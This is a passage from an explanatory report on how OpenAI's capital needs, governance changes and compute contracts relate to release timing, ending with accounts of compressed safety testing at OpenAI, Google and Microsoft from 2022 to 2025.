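- Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the cap. In a later statement on planning for AGI, it said that limiting returns removed the incentive to pursue profit "without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. A cap discourages extreme gambles, since investors gain nothing from returns above it, but it does much less to discourage ordinary haste. An investor whose stake has grown fivefold, under a cap of 100 times the investment, still gains from each further dollar as any shareholder does, and so has the same reason to want the next model released soon.

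OpenAI's plans for products changed quickly after it took investors. In the 2019 announcement, it said it was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. According to its own history, it found by 2020 that it had to show it could generate revenue before AGI to raise more capital, "so we built our first product". Few developers have so directly linked a product release to the need for capital. That need brought commercial release forward by years, although the statement does not show that OpenAI tested the product less than it otherwise would have.

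Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, noted that OpenAI's founders had set it up less than four years earlier to oppose the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology. A few months later Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the $1 billion petty cash compared with what the company would need. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder.

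Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received rights to its technology. Those rights excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept any AGI it built off the market. In the meantime, however, OpenAI depended on one investor for both money and compute.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so without anyone's consent. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The News International attributes his return to a rebellion by employees.

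Employees had a lot of money at stake. Many held rights to a share of the company's profits, and press reports at the time said that a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital would let them sell some of their holdings at a valuation of about $86 billion. The deal had not closed when the board removed Altman. Employees had reason to think that the buyers would withdraw unless he returned, and their holdings might be worth little if OpenAI fell apart.

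On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and said in it that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

Employees who quit would otherwise have lost their salaries and scattered among different companies, but the offer let them move together to a company that already had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's models. If the board had held firm and they had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of an organisation with almost no staff. Investors added to the pressure, and Reuters reported on the same day that some were considering suing the board. They might well have lost, because they had signed agreements that put the Charter first,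 whereas the employees could carry out their threat without going to court.

People still dispute what motivated the employees. Money was one motive, but many were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. Staff can also revolt at a nonprofit that has no investors.

The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman are also disputed. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board acted because it had lost trust in him, not because it was concerned about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information, including about safety processes. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman has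 maintained that he is honest.

There is no public evidence that the directors were trying to delay a model, so the episode did not directly test whether a nonprofit board can slow development. But it showed that the board could not enforce a decision that threatened the value of employees' shares once a rich partner was ready to hire those employees. A board that ordered a long pause might face the same two obstacles. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

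### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Fortune (2024) called it the largest venture capital round in history. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years.

A refundable investment works much like a loan. OpenAI could spend the money on compute immediately, but if the nonprofit's directors later refused to give up control, the company might have to find billions of dollars to repay investors. The directors could still refuse, but each round raised on such terms increased the amount OpenAI might have to repay.

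That December, OpenAI published its plan to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the business. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also listed as a drawback that the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a rule the founders of the 2019 company had presented as a safeguard.

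Fortune noted that the announcement linked to reports of rivals' growing popularity. Competition also added to the pressure on OpenAI to satisfy investors, since those who disliked its terms could buy shares in Anthropic or in Musk's company, xAI.

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a larger round, led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Part of the money depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) gives the conditional sum as $22.5 billion, while Sherwood News reports that a $20 billion investment was at risk. The first figure is probably SoftBank's remaining instalment, and the second is probably the amount by which the whole round would have shrunk.

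The attorneys general of Delaware and California were an obstacle to the December plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. In California, Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". By then, the company had dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. It did so after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

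SoftBank approved its investment anyway. Investors evidently cared more about getting ordinary shares without a cap than about removing the nonprofit altogether, so OpenAI had offered to give up more control than it needed to raise the money.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives ownership at closing as 26 per cent for the Foundation, about 27 per cent for Microsoft, and 47 per cent for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the profit caps are gone and that every shareholder now gains in proportion to the company's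 growth.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the outcome with the old structure and the abandoned plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | The corporation's own board | A board that the nonprofit appoints |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No, directors balance the two | On safety and security only |
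| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where the public would be better off with caution.

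Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights, and Fortune (2025) reports that it will have access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032. The nonprofit can therefore no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI has built it.

The Foundation's power rests on a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for Bonta's not objecting, and Jennings obtained much the same terms for Delaware. The ones that matter most for releases are these:

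- **Mission only.** On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- **Power to halt.** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- **Separate chair.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. He can attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer.
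- **Notice.** OpenAI must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a change in the corporation's mission.

On paper, this duty is stronger than the usual one for a public benefit corporation. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". For decisions that phrase doesn't cover, the directors may balance the mission against profit, as they could at any public benefit corporation.

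The Foundation's control has other weak points. Almost all of its directors also sit on the corporation's board, so if the Foundation overruled that board, mostly the same people would be reversing their own decision. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, and the attorneys general would get notice but no automatic veto. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board within a year. At closing, Microsoft, the employees and the other investors together held 74 per cent of the shares, enough to remove directors without the Foundation if they all agreed.

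The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. It had also delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and he said nobody had pushed back. So the committee has held up releases even though OpenAI has very large bills to pay. He did not say how long the delays lasted or give the reasons for them, and a delay of a few days would cost OpenAI little.

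Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more with its present resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 the campaign had found no sign of dedicated staff helping them oversee the corporation. OpenAI had also not yet named the second Foundation-only director, which it was required to do by late October. At trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

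### Musk v. OpenAI

Both men gave that evidence in a case that Musk had brought in 2024. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had since founded xAI, a direct competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), he alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his early donations of $38 million to build a business that would make them rich. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the 2025 restructuring, and award damages to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to himself. Reports of the damages he sought range from $79 billion to $150 billion.

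OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence that by 2018 Musk had agreed that OpenAI would probably need major investors for a for-profit arm.

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. A claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason. An antitrust claim over how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money remained undecided, and Musk announced an appeal.

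The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity, so neither Musk's supporters nor OpenAI can cite the case as a ruling in their favor on that question. The attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object to one transaction, but they did not endorse OpenAI's whole history.

### Was the money necessary?

OpenAI's defence is that it could not have pursued its mission on donations. The figures support this for building frontier models, since the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 was worth nearly six times all the cash that donors gave. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) adds that nonprofit status made it hard to offer employees equity, as rivals could. A nonprofit that stayed small might have kept its principles but had no say in how anyone built AGI.

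Critics answer that the mission never required OpenAI to build AGI itself. Under the Charter, the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve a good outcome, and a research group can do that on a much smaller budget. Critics also distinguish between raising money and removing limits. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* stresses that when OpenAI took investors in 2019, it added safeguards to keep the mission first. OpenAI then raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft under those safeguards.

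That point is weaker for the later rounds. Investors in October 2024 put money in under the old structure, but reportedly only with a way to get it back, which suggests that some would not have accepted a permanent cap on returns. By then OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars at a time from investors who could back its rivals on ordinary terms. If OpenAI had to stay at the frontier, the case for lifting the cap is fairly good, but the case for ending the nonprofit's control is much weaker, because OpenAI raised the money while the nonprofit kept control.

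Observers also disagree about whether the nonprofit received a fair price for what it gave up. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) describes the Foundation as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger settles for half of the victim's money. The nonprofit had owned all profit above the caps, which could have been worth far more than $130 billion if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined, and nothing if it did not. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps or the full terms of the warrant.

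## OpenAI's losses, compute contracts and investors in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left it free to sell ordinary shares, and it needed to sell many of them. Its costs that year were 2.6 times its revenue, and it had promised to buy computing capacity worth many times those costs.

### The 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gave figures from audited documents, and the Financial Times verified them independently. A writer at Fortune (2026) still reserved judgment because the documents had leaked and OpenAI's own filing might soon replace them.

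| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $5.6 billion more than its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving models to customers. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development. Sales and marketing costs grew fivefold, and OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion even without any spending on research. The operating loss grew more slowly than revenue, so it fell as a share of revenue from 237 per cent to 160 per cent.

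The net loss was much larger, at $60.35 billion, because it includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of warrants and of investors' convertible interests. Like Anthropic's charge, it arose because the company had become more valuable, and it used no cash. Smaller items, including interest income, offset about $2 billion of the charge. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the net loss to holders of other interests in the group. The remaining $38.53 billion, attributable to the company itself, is the figure in most news reports.

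The Financial Times described the charge somewhat differently. Its source put it at roughly $30 billion and did not expect it to recur, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*, which relays the report. The source may have been counting only the part that fell on OpenAI's own shareholders. The newspaper also reported a loss of $8 billion, excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items. That figure is closer to cash burn than to the cost of running the business, because it leaves out share-based pay and computing that OpenAI covered with Microsoft credits.

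About half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest shareholder. Zitron gives the total as $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, provided about 9 per cent of its revenue.

### What OpenAI has promised to buy

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and its capital expenditure for the quarter was only $46 million. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from a report by The Information, which had reviewed the financial statements. OpenAI also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. These do not count as debt, because a customer normally owes nothing until the supplier delivers. A promise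 to rent a data centre in 2029 therefore stays off the balance sheet in 2026, even if the customer cannot cancel it.

OpenAI wanted to own more of its computing capacity and spent much of 2025 looking for sites to build on, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, but found that it would pay a large premium to borrow. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, reportedly sharing the risk of cost overruns. At a one-gigawatt site in Texas, SoftBank's energy company builds and runs the data centre while OpenAI controls the design.

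The table lists the main agreements. The amounts for Microsoft and Amazon come from GeekWire, and those for Nvidia's 2026 deal come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. The CoreWeave, AMD and Broadcom figures deserve less confidence because they come from MEXC's *Gelembung $300B OpenAI*, an Indonesian-language article on a cryptocurrency exchange's news pages.

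| Supplier | What OpenAI would get | Reported value and term | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $250 billion | Purchase commitment |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, including 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | $138 billion, of which $100 billion runs over eight years | Signed contract, text not public |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of data centres | Part of a build-out with Oracle and SoftBank costing over $300 billion | Signed agreement |
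| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | $22.4 billion | Signed contracts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | 2026 to 2029 | Agreement, with share warrants that depend on milestones |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips and racks | 2026 to 2029 | Term sheet for the racks |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Chips, with an investment in OpenAI alongside | Investment of up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 5 gigawatts of its Vera Rubin systems | Alongside a $30 billion investment | Reported as a commitment |

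A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies plan to agree, but usually doesn't oblige either of them to pay. OpenAI's plans are larger than its contracts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, data centres for the 21 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia's 2026 deal would cost about $800 billion. The Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave contracts already account for up to $410 billion of the $665 billion. Some of the chips may go into data centres that OpenAI rents under those contracts, but much of the rest is probably still only planned, and OpenAI could reduce it.

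The firm part alone, $665 billion, is about 51 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. That averages $83 billion a year over eight years, but payments will start lower and rise as data centres open, so OpenAI has some time to increase its revenue.

### The plan to 2030

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and presented this as a moderation of earlier plans. A July presentation for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates the increase at 43 per cent but warns that the two figures may not cover the same things, since the February figure was for compute and the July one was for computing power and infrastructure.

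Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI will repay them later through rent and usage fees, some of them after 2030.

The July presentation also projected that revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 77 per cent a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown at that rate over the year to the end of September 2026, reaching $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But few companies keep growing so fast once they are that large.

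If OpenAI's revenue grew by 77 per cent a year, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. At 60 per cent a year, it would total about $570 billion, or $190 billion less. If OpenAI had committed to all of the compute in the plan and could not cut other costs, this shortfall would raise its cash burn from $278 billion to nearly $470 billion. The actual increase would be smaller, because OpenAI has not signed for all of that compute and would need less of it if it had fewer customers. The more of the plan it turns into binding contracts, the closer its cash burn would come to $470 billion.

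### What a delay costs when compute is fixed

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $12 billion. It pays $10 billion for compute under contracts it cannot reduce and $1 billion for everything else, so it makes a $1 billion profit. It then delays a model for safety testing, which costs it 10 per cent of the year's revenue.

| Billions of dollars | No delay | Delay, compute fixed | Delay, compute also falls 10% |
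|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Compute | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Other costs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Profit or loss | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

With fixed compute contracts, the delay turns the profit into a loss of $0.2 billion. If the developer could cut its compute bill in step with revenue, it would still make a profit of $0.8 billion. The developer with fixed contracts breaks even if it loses 8.3 per cent of its revenue, while the one with flexible contracts could lose half its revenue before making a loss.

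The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a delay loses 10 per cent of revenue, but customers may keep paying for the old model. Some evidence suggests that new models matter to OpenAI's sales. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a slowdown in the first half of 2026 and said that growth picked up after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also credited a productivity application and coding tools, so the model's own contribution is unclear. In addition, a company hoping to list its shares has reason to describe its launches as successes.

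Unlike the invented developer, OpenAI has no profit to lose. Losing 10 per cent of its 2025 revenue would have added $1.3 billion to an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. A loss-making developer can absorb that as long as investors keep funding it, which they will do if they expect the business to grow. A late model is therefore more dangerous to OpenAI if it makes investors doubt the company's planned growth than if it only reduces that year's sales.

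### Suppliers who are also investors

OpenAI's suppliers have provided much of the money it spends with them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon pledged $50 billion. Nvidia and SoftBank each pledged $30 billion, payable in three instalments. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion by March. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank* that OpenAI would spend most of the new capital on data centres, chips and cloud contracts with investors such as Amazon and Nvidia.

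In supplier financing of this kind, a supplier gives a customer money to buy its products and takes shares in return. Amazon is investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which has agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's computing over eight years. Amazon gains a large customer for its Trainium chips and a share of any rise in OpenAI's value, while OpenAI gets capacity that it couldn't have paid for out of revenue.

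AMD gave OpenAI warrants instead of buying its shares. The warrants let OpenAI acquire AMD shares as the two companies reach milestones. If they become valuable, they amount to a discount on AMD's chips, which OpenAI receives only if it goes ahead with the purchases.

These deals make demand for chips harder to judge, because part of a supplier's sales depends on its own investment in the buyer. They also concentrate risk. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both a customer and the value of its stake in OpenAI.

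A supplier that owns shares in OpenAI has mixed incentives about how quickly OpenAI releases models. It earns more when OpenAI uses more computing, and a new model that attracts customers increases that use. But it also wants OpenAI to survive for eight years, and it can be more patient than a bank waiting for an interest payment. The compute contracts probably create more pressure than the shares do, since OpenAI has to pay for the computing whatever its shareholders think about a delay.

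### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Investors had made earlier rounds depend on OpenAI's restructuring, and Amazon also set conditions. It agreed to invest $15 billion at the end of March 2026. The other $35 billion falls under a separate letter, which Amazon filed with the SEC. Two days before the companies signed, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI.

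The signed terms match only part of that report. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes before a listing. It must buy them all when the earlier of two events occurs:

- **A listing.** OpenAI notifies Amazon that it is preparing to list in the United States. Amazon then has four weeks from the notice, or five business days from OpenAI's public filing of a Form S-1, whichever ends later.
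- **A milestone.** OpenAI meets "specified milestones" and sends a funding notice. Amazon must pay within five business days.

Amazon redacted the definition of the milestones in the public copy, so the claim about AGI remains unconfirmed. GeekWire thinks Altman signalled that the claim was wrong when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark does not quite settle the matter, because a contract that stops at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's once did, is different from one that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI.

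Amazon can also refuse to pay if, for instance, OpenAI is insolvent or has agreed to sell itself. GeekWire reports that the commitment ends if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ends. Otherwise, it expires at the end of 2028. Amazon's price per share is fixed. At OpenAI's valuation in November 2026, shares that would cost Amazon $35 billion were worth about $50 billion, so it had a good reason to buy them without waiting for either event.

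If Amazon has not yet bought the shares, the listing clause gives OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to file publicly. That could create pressure to release models in the months before a filing in order to show fast growth, but the clause does not make any particular release date a condition. A technical milestone might do so, or it might reward OpenAI for internal results that it never releases. Outsiders can't tell which while the definition is secret.

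### The weaker market of November 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and press reports suggested it could list as early as September. At the end of September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026) quotes him as wanting to make decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The company was then in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as a bridge to a listing in 2027.

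Investors became less optimistic within weeks. Reports in September had put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, but in October the Financial Times reported a net figure of $50 billion, and AI shares fell. The two figures may differ because only one includes money that OpenAI passes on to partners. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* also mentions investors' worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares were lowering their valuations too.

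By 6 November OpenAI had received about $11 billion in a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The round could grow to $20 billion in the following weeks, and banks were seeking more money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

By one measure, capital had hardly become more expensive. OpenAI's valuation was 47 per cent higher than in March, and it gave up less than 1 per cent of the company for the $11 billion. But investors would supply less money than before. Projected burn of $278 billion over five years averages $56 billion a year, so $20 billion would cover a little over four months. The March round was six times as large, but some of it arrives in instalments that depend on other companies' ability to raise money. Dina reports that SoftBank was issuing about $11 billion of bonds to cover its next payment to OpenAI.

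### Faster releases or lower spending?

A developer that cannot raise as much as it planned has to earn more, spend less or find someone else to pay. The need to earn more encourages early releases, especially if the company wants to show growth before going public. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security work, the day before Bloomberg reported the $11 billion. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the talks had gone on for more than a month and developers often launch products.

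OpenAI cannot easily reduce spending it has already committed to in signed contracts, so cuts have to come from marketing, staff, smaller products and contracts that are still only planned. In 2026, for example, it shut down Sora, its video model, and narrowed its focus to core products for developers and businesses, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Investors were still eager at the time, so costs were a concern well before money became scarce. Closing a product can also speed up other releases by freeing chips and staff.

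In the last days of September, with the $30 billion round under discussion and a listing still ahead, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. This is better evidence against a simple link between fundraising and haste, because a company trying above all to impress investors would have found a way to release the model. But one of Bloomberg's sources said at the time that investors were driving the demand for shares, and Altman expected them to be patient, so OpenAI could risk disappointing some of them.

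By November OpenAI had less room to do that. It will probably respond to scarcer money first by signing fewer new contracts, since its unsigned plans are large and cutting them costs little straight away. The pressure to release systems would grow later if the data centres it has already committed to opened before it had the revenue to pay for them.

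## Testing time and release dates from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2

In the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees and outside testers at several companies complained that managers were rushing safety work to meet launch dates. OpenAI depended on investors throughout, while Google and Microsoft could pay for their models out of existing profits. If the need for capital were the main reason for the rush, Google and Microsoft should have rushed less than OpenAI.

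### Google and Microsoft hurry out chatbots

Google had been cautious before ChatGPT. In 2020 it announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The article is a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report that drew on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees.

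Google's attitude changed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, summoned four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas, disrupting their weekend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that by late January Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. Meta employees were also circulating memos asking for faster approvals at their company.

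In March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, its new chatbot, because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who ran their team, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to people familiar with it. Gennai said that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks they had missed. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March. The company said it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

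Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February. Ethicists and other employees had warned in 2022 that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce its own AI policies. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on AI ethics had let it "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

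Rivalry is a well-documented motive here. Walker told the executives who reviewed new technology that releasing AI was Google's priority. The Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that month that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. Neither company needed investors' money to stay in business. Google had the same source of income when it held Meena back in 2020 as when it released Bard in 2023, and the main change between those years was the arrival of ChatGPT.

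Microsoft's leaders seem to have wanted speed even before ChatGPT came out. Satya Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, and in October the company moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. Some leaders also regarded release as a form of testing. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who said in February 2023 that "you have to get it out and test it with people".

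### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it requires. Two months later, three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

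A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that it had a single week for testing, which he said was long enough to complete the tests, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". In April the team had agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested if the results were alarming. The team practised in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners, said the company had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

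Nobody quoted in the report claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and employees had expected the model to pass. The complaint was that OpenAI had set the launch date before it knew the results. With an earlier version ready, OpenAI could at least have launched on time without releasing a model that failed the tests.

The accounts contain no explanation for the rushed testing beyond the release date. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a release date, but he did not explain why the company had chosen that date. The evaluators' bill was tiny compared with OpenAI's research budget for the year, so the company was short of time for testing rather than money.

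### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much larger reduction in testing time. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but was giving testers only days for o3, a new reasoning model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that the information came from eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers. It also reports that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months.

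Testers and former staff also criticised which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised that for some tests it would fine-tune models, or train them further on specialised data, to see what a determined criminal might get from them. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, and then released a later version.

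OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient through automation and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The sources attribute OpenAI's rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a tester who gave a slightly different reason: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Customer demand is a financial reason to release sooner, but it would apply to a company with no investors too. The SoftBank funding round a month earlier is consistent with the idea that fundraising made OpenAI hurry, but none of these accounts connects the two.

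Investor pressure alone does not easily explain why testing got shorter, because OpenAI had been taking investors' money since 2019 and still tested GPT-4 for six months. If those six months ran up to GPT-4's release in March 2023, they began before ChatGPT came out, when few rivals were close. OpenAI tested faster once it had both strong rivals and a much greater need for capital.

Records from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, support the testers' account of short periods. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. In November 2025 it spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, and published a dated log:

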